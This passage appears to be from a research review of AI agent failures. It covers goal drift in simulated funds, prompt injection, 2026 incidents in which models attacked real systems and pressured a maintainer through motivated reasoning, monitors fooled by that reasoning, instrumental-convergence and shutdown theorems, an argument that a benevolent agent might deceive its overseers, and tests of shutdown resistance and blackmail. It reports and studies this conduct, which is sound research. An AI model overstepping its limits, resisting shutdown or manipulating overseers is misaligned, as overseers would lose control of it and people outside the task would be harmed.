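Some of the text an agent reads will conflict with its system prompt, so developers publish general guidance on what their models should do. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by source, in what is called an *instruction hierarchy*. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of the business that builds a product on the model, then the user's. Text that the model comes across, such as a web page, has no authority by default. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution has a similar order of trust but leaves more to the model's judgment. It has few absolute prohibitions and explains the reasons for most of its guidance, so that the model can decide what to do in unforeseen cases.

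A strict ranking of instructions is easier to check, because anyone can see whether the model followed the higher-ranking one. But a ranking only settles whose instruction takes priority, and a power company's agent may meet a situation that no instruction covers. Judgment covers more situations, but the outcome depends on how the model interprets its situation. In both cases, developers have to train the model to act on the document, and that training has to keep working throughout a long task.

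### Goal drift in a simulated investment fund

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, define *goal drift* as an agent's tendency to depart over time from the goal in its instructions. They give the example of a coding agent that is allowed to change only certain files. It respects the limit at first, then gradually starts editing files in forbidden directories.

In one experiment, a language model manages the portfolio of a fictional firm, Apex Capital. The system prompt gives it the goal of either maximizing profits or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each step is one trading quarter. The stocks fall into two groups, one for each goal, so money that serves one goal cannot serve the other. The researchers put the agent under pressure with news of competitors' success, emails from unhappy stakeholders and distracting technical questions.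 Once an agent starts to drift, it also receives news articles praising the change. None of these messages contains an instruction to change its goal.

To score drift, Arike and colleagues compared each run with a baseline run without pressure:

$$GD=\max(0,\;\phi_b-\phi_e)$$

Here $\phi_b$ is the share of the available budget that the agent puts into stocks that fit its goal in the baseline run, and $\phi_e$ is the same share in the run with pressure. An agent whose share falls from 80% to 60% has a drift score of 0.2. The subtraction keeps an agent's ordinary investing mistakes from counting as drift.

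Researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs in each condition. When the system prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximize profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimize emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted the most from the profit goal. Drift under pressure nearly disappeared when the researchers added sentences that called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other goal.

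That remedy suggests that much of the drift was misspecification. A fund manager told to maximize profits, who then hears from the fund's own stakeholders that they care about pollution, could reasonably conclude that the fund wants some of both. The short prompt had no instructions for handling such messages. Arike and colleagues also noticed that emails worked better when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty than when they bluntly demanded a change. Developers train models to have these qualities, so the emails may have put the model's training in conflict with its prompt.

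A second experiment is harder to explain this way. The system prompt told the agent to pursue profits only until the fund reached a certain size, as a means to its real goal of reducing emissions. An agent in this position may adopt the means as a permanent end, which is called *intrinsification*. All prompts used the emphatic wording and told the agent to sell its high-emission stocks after the switch. Drift still grew with the length of the first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put a smaller share of its budget into low-emission stocks than in the baseline. Even after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it drifted only slightly, by keeping some stocks it should have sold. The other models also drifted more by failing to sell than by buying the wrong stocks.

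Arike and colleagues tested several explanations for this drift. When they replaced the record of the first phase with one long message that repeated a single token, most drift scores were much lower, so the distance between the system prompt and the current step cannot be the main cause. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, and drift rose with the number of replaced replies. They conclude that the main cause is pattern-matching, in which the model continues the kind of behaviour it finds in its record. They call this evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. The random-string test is also flawed, because an agent that copies the strings buys and sells nothing and so gets the maximum drift score through a failure of capability, not by pursuing a competing goal.

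In a final test, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet continued each other's records. GPT-4o mini drifted less than when it continued its own, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's new investments drifted for the first time.

### Drift inherited from a weaker agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) took this last idea further with newer models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and the standard and "thinking" versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The thinking versions write out their reasoning before they act. The researchers changed the drift score to measure how the money is invested at each moment, so an agent that corrects its mistakes can return to zero.

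All the newer models kept to the profit goal through 30 quarters of direct pressure, apart from minor fluctuations, while GPT-4o-mini drifted. Menon and colleagues then gave each newer model the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had the newer model manage the fund for ten more quarters with the same system prompt. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini model continued the drift and generally made it worse. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but did not fully pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

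The effect was stronger when the inherited record contained a change of goal. In that record, GPT-4o-mini pursued low emissions as a temporary goal for 32 quarters, then managed the fund for ten quarters in which it should have pursued profits. Of the models that took over, only GPT-5.1 consistently reduced its drift score to zero within ten quarters. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the environmental stocks they had inherited. Someone who asked these agents about their goal, or watched only their new purchases, would have missed the problem.

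The wording of the system prompt also affected recovery. GPT-5-mini recovered fully from the drift it inherited under pressure only when the prompt explicitly required it to use the whole budget, including money already in stocks. The other models improved little or not at all with the clearer prompt.

Menon and colleagues also tested what happens when people change the objective partway through. An agent pursued profits for 15 quarters, then the researchers rewrote its system prompt to make low emissions the goal, leaving the rest of its record unchanged. In a separate test of the instruction hierarchy, they set profits as the goal in the system prompt and low emissions as the goal in a user message directly after it.

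| Model | Continuing a drifted record under pressure | System prompt rewritten midway | User contradicts system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Return to the goal | Follow the new prompt | Follow the system prompt in every run |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopts the drift | Keeps the old goal | Follows the system prompt more often than any model except the GPT-5 models |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | Adopts the drift | Follows the new prompt | Usually follows the user |

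Qwen3-235B was fairly good at ranking instructions but bad at resisting drift, so training a model to respect the system prompt may not stop it from drifting. Editing an agent's instructions partway through a task may not be enough to correct it either. After the prompt changed, the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept the old goal, while its thinking version usually switched. However, the researchers did not tell the agents about the change. Announcing it, or restarting the agents with an empty record, might have been enough to make them switch.

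Inherited drift was weaker in a simulated emergency room. The system prompt told agents to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while the messages pressed them to treat the sickest first. At each step, a critical patient had a 20% chance of dying. Most models kept to the insurance rule under this pressure. When models took over a record in which an agent had already drifted, only Qwen3-235B clearly failed to return to the rule. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is less ambiguous than managing a portfolio. By their measure, an agent that helps a dying uninsured patient first has drifted. A low drift score therefore shows only that an agent followed its instructions, and doesn't address Wiener's concern about whether people have specified the right purpose.

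### Objects that look like goals

Something in an agent's surroundings can also distract it, even when nobody is applying pressure. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through small mazes to a goal square. The model saw the whole maze as text and chose one move at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run.

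The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key, though some of those would have gone that way by chance. In mazes with two equally short paths, one containing a useless key, the agent collected the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance with about a hundred runs of each kind.

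The loss was small, but the agent had no reward or instruction to collect keys in these mazes. In the Procgen game, keys at least helped to open chests during training. GPT-OSS-20B may have learned the association from text, where keys are usually worth having. If so, the attraction should be present from the first move and weaken if the researchers call the object a stone, whereas drift would grow during the run. Arghal and colleagues did not report such a test.

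### False observations and wrong interpretations

An agent can also do the wrong thing while pursuing the objective it was given, because its choices depend on what it takes to be true. Suppose someone sends the power company's agent a forged notice that a repair crew is working on a line. The agent switches the line off to protect the crew and leaves a district without power. An instruction hierarchy would not prevent this, because the notice contains a false claim rather than an instruction.

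In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, Raghavan and Schneier go through Boyd's loop and list what can go wrong at each step:

- *Observe:* the agent takes in false sensor data or a text planted by an attacker.
- *Orient:* someone has tampered with the training data or the stored context that the model uses to interpret what it observes.
- *Decide:* further training has corrupted the model's choices, or the model is pursuing a flawed reward.
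- *Act:* a tool does something other than what its description suggests, so a sensible decision has the wrong effect.

Only the decision step involves the objective directly, so an attacker can redirect the agent at the other steps without changing its objective. Boyd's pilots had some protection because a radar return comes from a physical object, although stealth and jamming could still fool them. An agent that reads text has less protection because anyone can write a false statement. An agent that summarizes its own history may also carry a planted message into the summary, so an error can outlast the observation that caused it.

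Raghavan and Schneier consider *prompt injection*, an attack in which a model mistakes untrusted text for an instruction, especially hard to prevent. They trace it to the design of language models, which process trusted and untrusted text in the same way. They doubt that an instruction hierarchy can solve it, because an attacker can claim a higher rank. They conclude that an agent can have any two of speed, intelligence and security, but not all three. They argue from how models work and do not measure how often attacks succeed. Their argument applies most strongly to defences inside the model. If the power company requires a second, independent source before anyone switches off a line, the forged notice fails however the agent interprets it.

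### Misjudging whether surroundings are real

In a series of incidents in 2026, models misjudged whether they were in a simulation, even though no attacker was involved. All of the incidents happened during *capture-the-flag* exercises, where a model has to retrieve hidden information from a simulated computer network. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. The people who wrote the prompts introduced the false belief by telling the models that they had no internet access, when a misconfiguration had left the connection open. They also didn't specify which systems were in scope.

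The models interpreted their surroundings differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the company shared a name with the fictional target and could be reached from the exercise network. An unreleased research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was looking at a complete replica. It stopped its attack as soon as it realized the mistake, but in most reruns it continued. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while publishing a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

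In July, Anthropic largely accepted such statements and said the models attacked because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that their reasoning was biased towards that belief. Its researchers showed each tool result from the Mythos 5 incident, on its own, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results likely to come from real systems, while the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way during the incident. The researchers also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers soon after settling on its plan, but in only about 15% by action 250 of roughly 1,880.

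Correct beliefs might not have been enough to stop the model. In one experiment, Anthropic reran it from the point where it was about to commit to the plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The evidence raised the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs either way. It gave up its original route completely only when a line in its input explicitly said that it was dealing with a live host on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22% of runs.

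AISI, the British institute that had earlier found models cheating in its tests, had a similar incident in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs. This time the internet connection was deliberate. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm but still treats the incident as serious.

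Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation to find out what role the model's beliefs had played. They edited the summary of earlier work from which the model resumed its task, inserting as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Once they had inserted about four, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it attacked in every run when it resumed the task, even with all 16 pieces in the summary. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

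Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct.

Järviniemi and colleagues describe Mythos 5's conduct as a form of "motivated reasoning", probably in favour of finishing the task. For example, the model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also gave more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

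Biased reasoning also makes an agent harder to supervise. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the claim that everything was simulated. Its live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught this kind of behaviour in tests.

### What each diagnosis predicts

If an agent has drifted, it should have behaved well at first and worse as the record grew, and a fresh reminder should help. The fund experiments with a temporary goal fit this pattern, as does one of Anthropic's experiments with Mythos 5, in which researchers reminded the model that only systems named in the task were in scope. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three turns of its own work followed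 the reminder.

Mythos 5 kept to its assigned objective in Anthropic's incident. After more than 1,800 actions it was still trying to retrieve the hidden information, and it had settled on its harmful plan within the first 70. Its interpretation of its surroundings drifted, and each step seems to have made the next more likely. Repeating the limits every few turns might have helped, but repeating the objective would not have, since the model was already pursuing it.

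If the fault is misspecification, adding what the instructions left out should stop the behaviour. Opus 4.7 did attack far less often when Anthropic's researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, and the "DO NOT ATTACK" section stopped 22 of 25 attacks by Mythos 5. But Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 100 simulated exercises with a specified target in scope, and Mythos 5 still tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of them. A clearer prompt would reduce the risk but not remove it.

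If goal misgeneralization were the cause, Mythos 5 would have learned a goal such as finishing the task. The same failure should recur under many prompts, though the model might still give the right answers in familiar situations. This explanation fits the difference between what Mythos 5 said when questioned and what it did. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have carried over to direct questions better than to long, difficult tasks. If so, more training on such tasks should help, and Anthropic found that adding alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning in a separate test.

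If training rewarded finishing a task by any means, the objective was misspecified in the training score, at an earlier stage than the prompt. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did without access to the training data. Anthropic searched its own training data and found biased reasoning in some training runs, but this did not become more common as training went on, and the company could not identify a single cause.

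The other models' results in the 100 exercises are also hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently on a real network. The newer Claude models often suspected that they were in an alignment test, which may explain some of their restraint. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles when it didn't go through with an attack, so a more capable model with the same learned goal might have gone ahead.

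## Why an agent with a settled objective may resist correction

People could repair most of the failures described so far if they noticed them in time and the agent let them step in. The utility company could rewrite a bad score, retrain an agent that had learned the wrong goal, or restart one that had drifted. Each repair requires the agent to stop or to accept a change, and the agent may have a reason to prevent that. The reason is strongest when its objective is *settled*, meaning that the agent has no doubt about the objective and learns nothing about it from human intervention. Such an agent treats an engineer's attempt to switch it off like a storm or any other threat to the power supply.

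### From almost any goal to self-preservation

The argument goes back to a lecture that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave in March 2008 and published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). The paper behind the lecture opens with a robot built only to play chess. Omohundro argued that unless its designers take special care, the robot will resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety.

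In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this into a thesis called *instrumental convergence*. Some things help to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom listed self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. The argument for self-preservation and goal preservation has these steps:

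1. An agent takes the action that it expects to advance its goal most, and it judges every action by the goal it has now.
2. Most goals take time, or the agent could always achieve them more fully or more securely, so there is nearly always something left for it to do.
3. If people shut the agent down, it will do none of that work. If they give it another goal, it will work for that one instead.
4. Judged by its present goal, both events therefore usually make the future worse.
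5. The agent understands this and can prevent the events at a lower cost than they would impose.
6. So an agent with almost any goal will try to prevent people from shutting it down or changing its goal.

An agent may resist a change to its goal mainly because it judges the change by the goal it has now. Suppose engineers plan to score an agent that runs a power grid on safe repairs instead of outages. The changed agent would do well by the new score, but the present agent evaluates the plan by the outage count, so it treats a successor that tolerates more outages as a loss. This argument does not assume that the agent fears death or wants power.

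An agent can sometimes serve its goal by changing it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of criminal systems that agree to be "rehabilitated", adding law-abiding terms to their goals to avoid imprisonment. It also notes that if an agent has spread copies of itself, losing any one copy matters less, but each copy still has some reason to preserve itself because it is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

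The usefulness of staying switched on does not show that an agent will resist being switched off. That also depends on how much time and effort resistance would take, how likely it is to succeed, and what else the agent could be doing. For example, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow admits in *Instrumental Divergence* that a billion dollars would be useful, but is not at all likely to try to earn it, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail.

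### Thornley's theorem

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) proved a version of the step from having a preference to acting on it. In his setup, an agent knows that people may press a button that shuts it down. It expects them to press the button with probability $g$ if it leaves the button alone, a lower probability $f$ if it tries to prevent the pressing, and a higher probability $h$ if it tries to cause the pressing. The agent's choice affects nothing else.

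The theorem covers any agent that meets six conditions:

- Adding or removing other options never changes which of two prospects it prefers.
- It looks at least one step ahead and takes into account what it would do next.
- It does not care about tampering with the button as such, only about what happens as a result.
- Shifting probability between prospects that it values equally makes no difference to it.
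- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of getting whichever of two prospects it prefers.

An agent with a settled objective will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press. If it prefers what it expects to happen after a press, it will reliably try to cause one.

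The reasoning is easiest to follow for an agent that puts numbers on outcomes, although the theorem does not require this. Let $U$ be the value of carrying on and $P$ the value of shutting down. Trying to prevent the pressing, instead of leaving the button alone, then changes the agent's expected value by

$$(g-f)(U-P).$$

This is positive whenever $U$ is greater than $P$, however small the difference. For example, suppose carrying on is worth 10, shutting down is worth 4, and the probabilities $f$, $g$ and $h$ are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Then preventing a press is worth 9.4, leaving the button alone is worth 8.2, and causing a press is worth 6.4.

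An agent that was indifferent between carrying on and shutting down would have no reason to tamper with its shutdown button. Thornley's second theorem suggests that a useful agent will seldom be indifferent. Suppose an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in each run, and prefers more facts to fewer when comparing runs of the same length. If it can compare any two outcomes and its preferences are consistent, it can be indifferent between a given short run and at most one long run. It can therefore be indifferent in at most six of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long one. In the other pairs, of which there are at least 30, it prefers one of the two runs, and tampering with the button may be a way to get it.

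A third theorem drops the assumption that the agent loses nothing by tampering. To be useful, an agent should be patient enough to pass up finding 50 facts today in order to find 101 tomorrow. But then it will also prefer finding nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today and then shutting down. If disabling the shutdown button takes all day, the agent has reason to spend the day doing so. A more patient agent would give up even more to disable the button, so designers face a tradeoff between patience, which makes an agent useful, and willingness to shut down.

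The obvious remedy is to train the agent to avoid tampering, so that the condition about tampering no longer holds. Thornley thinks this may help but cannot give much assurance. An agent rewarded for not blocking a person's way to the button might learn to avoid only that. It could still mislead the operator, build a decoy button or get another agent to do the blocking. The learned aversion could also be too weak to withstand an opportunity much greater than any in training. This is goal misgeneralization again, applied to the safety measure. Thornley has since explored agents that have no preference between futures of different lengths, which breaks the assumption that they can compare any two outcomes.

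### Clark's case of a benevolent agent

Thornley's theorem applies to good goals as well as bad ones. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, asks what would happen if an agent's goal really were human welfare, specified correctly. Clark uses a stricter idea of a settled objective. The agent must expect human intervention neither to tell it anything about its goal nor to correct its own mistakes in pursuing that goal. An override then has only costs. If people override the agent with probability $v$, and an override costs the goal $L$ on average, the agent expects to achieve

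$$X^*-vL,$$

where $X^*$ is what it would expect to achieve if nobody ever intervened. With a 5% chance of an override that would cost 40 points, the agent expects to lose 2 points. It has a reason to lower the probability if it can do so for less.

Clark considers four ways an agent could respond to people who can override it: comply, make itself indispensable, influence them, or remove them. An agent whose only goal was to make paperclips might consider all four. Getting rid of humanity would defeat the goal of human welfare, but the people who can override the agent are a small part of humanity, and a goal of total welfare does not protect their authority. The agent might leave them the off switch but ensure they never use it, either by arranging things so that a shutdown would cause chaos or by selecting what they hear so that they never see a reason to intervene.

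An agent devoted to welfare may still want to avoid its overseers' decisions. Clark argues that overseers also respond to legal liability, competition and political pressure, so some of their interventions will reduce welfare.

An agent that adds up welfare may also resist correction because its overseers are few. Suppose 20 people can override a grid agent that serves 10 million customers, and each person's welfare counts as 1. Even if deceiving the overseers ruined their lives, they would lose at most 20 in total. If deceiving them raised each customer's welfare by three millionths, the customers would gain 30 in total, so the agent would calculate that the deception is worthwhile.

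Clark accepts that the argument fails in several cases. If living under an unaccountable machine is bad for everyone, the loss grows with the population, and the small number of overseers no longer matters. If the goal treats autonomy as a limit the agent may never cross, rather than as a quantity to weigh against others, it forbids manipulating even one overseer. If overrides are already very rare, the agent has little to gain from making them rarer. And if the agent expects its overseers to catch some of its errors, it has a reason to keep the override working.

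The condition about errors probably excludes most well-designed agents. A coding agent whose users regularly find its bugs would have to ignore much evidence to conclude that correction never helps. Clark acknowledges that researchers dispute how common settled goals are, and that nobody has tested whether agents are settled about their own competence. The argument shows that a good goal isn't enough to make an agent subordinate, but not that real agents reason this way. In a model called the off-switch game, uncertainty about the objective can reverse the incentive to resist correction.

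### How strong the convergence is

Gallow tests Bostrom's thesis on Sia, an imaginary superintelligent agent with desires drawn at random from all possible desires. In a one-off choice between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if only one keeps her running. Over a series of choices, however, she tends to preserve her desires and keep more choices open for later. She also somewhat favours actions that leave less to chance.

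An agent may preserve its goals because doing so leaves it more outcomes to choose from. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or accept new desires that will make it take the first prize. There are three possible outcomes, and two of them require keeping its desires. If the values it assigns to the three outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, there is a two-in-three chance that the best outcome is one of those two.

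Gallow finds no such bias towards survival. In one example, an agent called Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which kills her one time in six. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Most of her possible plans involve playing at least once, so an agent that favours options that lead to further choices will tend to play.

This is a good objection to the claim that nearly every possible goal leads to self-preservation. It matters less for deployed agents, whose developers do not pick goals at random. A company trains an agent to finish tasks, and an agent usually has to keep running to finish one. Clark replies to Gallow similarly, deriving the need to persist from the goal itself rather than from a tendency across all goals. Gallow also concedes that Sia may be unlikely to let people shut her down in order to change her desires, which is a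 large part of what correction requires.

Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and questions whether the existing accounts support dangerous convergence.

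*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds at least some truth in the thesis but gives reasons to doubt that it predicts much. Without knowing an agent's goals, we cannot always rank its options by how much power they give it. The thesis is more informative about agents with a good chance of getting absolute or near-absolute power, which would also be the hardest to test safely.

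### From some resistance to catastrophic resistance

The usual answer to the claim that somebody would switch off an AI before it destroyed humanity is that agents resist shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this answer needs more support than anyone has given it. Its proponents must show that agents would resist even when continuing would lead to a catastrophe and people had asked them to stop. An agent may have several goals, and one of them, such as respecting human preferences, can outweigh self-preservation. A catastrophe would also prevent an agent from achieving many of the goals it might have.

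Thorstad's main objection to Thornley's theorem concerns conditional preferences. When Thorstad's dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, he would rather eat it than not, but he would rather drop it if Thorstad asks him to. Thornley's model describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to do anything. Once a request is added, the agent may no longer expect carrying on to be better, because the request is evidence that something may be about to go badly wrong. Tampering with the shutdown button also becomes disobedience, and an agent that cares about human preferences will not be indifferent to that, so one of Thornley's conditions fails.

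A settled objective limits how much an agent can learn from a request to stop. An agent certain that it should minimize outages might still stop when engineers ask, because it infers that they have spotted a fault. But it would have no such reason to stop if they wanted to replace the objective because the outage count was the wrong measure. It might obey anyway if it cared about obeying, but then people would need to know that this concern was general and strong enough, and Thornley thinks nobody can currently check that. Thorstad replies that an agent can be far from perfectly obedient and still heed an emphatic warning about a catastrophe.

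Thorstad also criticizes a 2023 argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. They start with a function that makes shutdown the best choice in a new situation, then swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent could keep returning to. If the agent cares enough about the future, the new function favours staying on. When there are many such states, only a small minority of functions favour shutdown. Thorstad objects that training does shape behaviour in new situations. A system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it has never seen an albino snake. Friedl and colleagues' result on ambiguous training has a similar weakness.

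Thorstad is right that these arguments don't establish catastrophic resistance, but much less resistance is enough to undermine an agent's subordination to its operator. If an operator tells a grid agent to stop and it finishes its edit first, it has made a decision that belonged to the operator and could cause an ordinary blackout.

### Resistance that depends on the wording

Some models have resisted shutdown in tests. In one test that Thorstad recounts, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The emails both revealed the planned shutdown and gave the model material for blackmail, so the test shows what a model may do in an extreme case but does not measure how often it would resist in ordinary work.

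Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran what Thorstad considers the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance. They asked thirteen models to solve a list of maths problems, using a command to call up each new problem. Partway through, the models learned that using the command again would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

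Telling the models to comply with shutdown requests reduced the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers added that the models should comply even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its rate fell to 2% only when they said the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a follow-up by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, examined the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same environment. The model resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal, and it stopped resisting when the prompt made clear that complying with shutdown came first. According to Thorstad, Rajamanoharan and Nanda also eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining that they could let the shutdown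 happen by calling up the next problem. Resistance also disappeared when the models were told that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

The models did not resist more when they learned that they would be wiped, which counts against self-preservation as a goal. Unclear priorities explain much of the original behaviour, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think that the shutdown mattered more. But their behaviour also fits Omohundro's argument, because stopping would have left the task undone. A clearer instruction can outweigh that reason to resist without removing it. Ambiguity also does not easily explain why Grok 4 resisted in two thirds of runs after the researchers had told it what to do if the shutdown interrupted its work.

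### Shutdown requests in the middle of real tasks

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested shutdown on a much larger scale. They cut off a record of an agent's work at some point, inserted a shutdown request and asked a model to continue. They ran 63,000 tests, covering seven models, 150 tasks or sessions, six wordings of the request and ten cut-off points. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified (problems from real software projects) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and the sessions came from SWE-chat (recorded sessions with developers).

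Each model had the information needed to recognize its trusted operator and could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for the request's digital signature to be checked. Biyani and colleagues counted a model as non-compliant if it postponed, refused, or proposed more work on the task. The non-compliance rate was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench, and 1.4% on SWE-chat. On SWE-chat, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 6.1% of tests, Kimi K3 in 1.8%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 1.7%, while the other four models always complied.

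Before adding the signature check, Biyani and colleagues ran a smaller version of the two benchmark tests, with 300 responses per model on each. In that version, the shutdown request was plain text from a sender the model had no reason to recognize. The researchers also hid shutdown requests in files and database results that the models read during Terminal-Bench tasks. An agent should ignore these hidden requests, because otherwise anyone who could edit a file could switch it off.

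| Model | SWE-bench non-compliance, with and without check | Terminal-Bench non-compliance, with and without check | Stopped by a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9%, 8.7% | 11.7%, 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6%, 16.0% | 8.5%, 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3%, 11.0% | 3.9%, 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6%, 6.7% | 1.1%, 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.4%, 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
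| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0%, 0.3% | 0.3%, 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1%, 3.7% | 0.0%, 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Uncertainty about who had authority seems to explain Fable 5's results. On Terminal-Bench, it ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned requests to stop and nearly all the planted ones, but it almost always stopped when it could verify the request. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a low rate of non-compliance, but it usually stopped no matter who asked, so an intruder could stop it as easily as an authorized user could.

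The comparison does not isolate the effect of the signature, because the version with the check also told models who their operator was and reminded them in each request that they could verify it. Either might have made them more willing to stop. Without the check, 77% of the non-compliant responses continued the task without formally postponing or refusing. That may be resistance, or it may be the habit of continuing a record that Arike and colleagues found in their investment agents.

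### Why models said they continued

Another language model sorted the non-compliant responses in the main tests by the reason given. In 38.6% of those on Terminal-Bench, the tested model called the request suspicious. Most of these responses came from Qwen, and few used the signature check that could have verified the request. On SWE-bench, 52.1% of non-compliant responses gave no reason. In 18.5% of those on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop without asking for a delay but chose the postpone action, which looks more like a mistake in using the controls than resistance.

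In other responses, the stated reason was the unfinished task. About a quarter of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat gave the reason that the task came first, compared with 22% on Terminal-Bench and 12% on SWE-bench. In others, the reason was that the task was nearly finished. Kimi K3 once verified a shutdown request and then postponed the shutdown because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". When a message told Kimi that it had used 95% of its token budget and must stop, Kimi took this as a reason to apply the fix quickly. These are only stated reasons, and as Anthropic found with Mythos 5, a model's reasoning may be biased towards what it is about to do anyway.

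The timing of a request also affected compliance. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of the record to 1.2% near the end, and claims to be nearly finished became more frequent. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mainly because it treated fewer of the later requests as suspicious. The same model might therefore need clearer proof of authority early in a task and, later, a firmer instruction to leave work unfinished.

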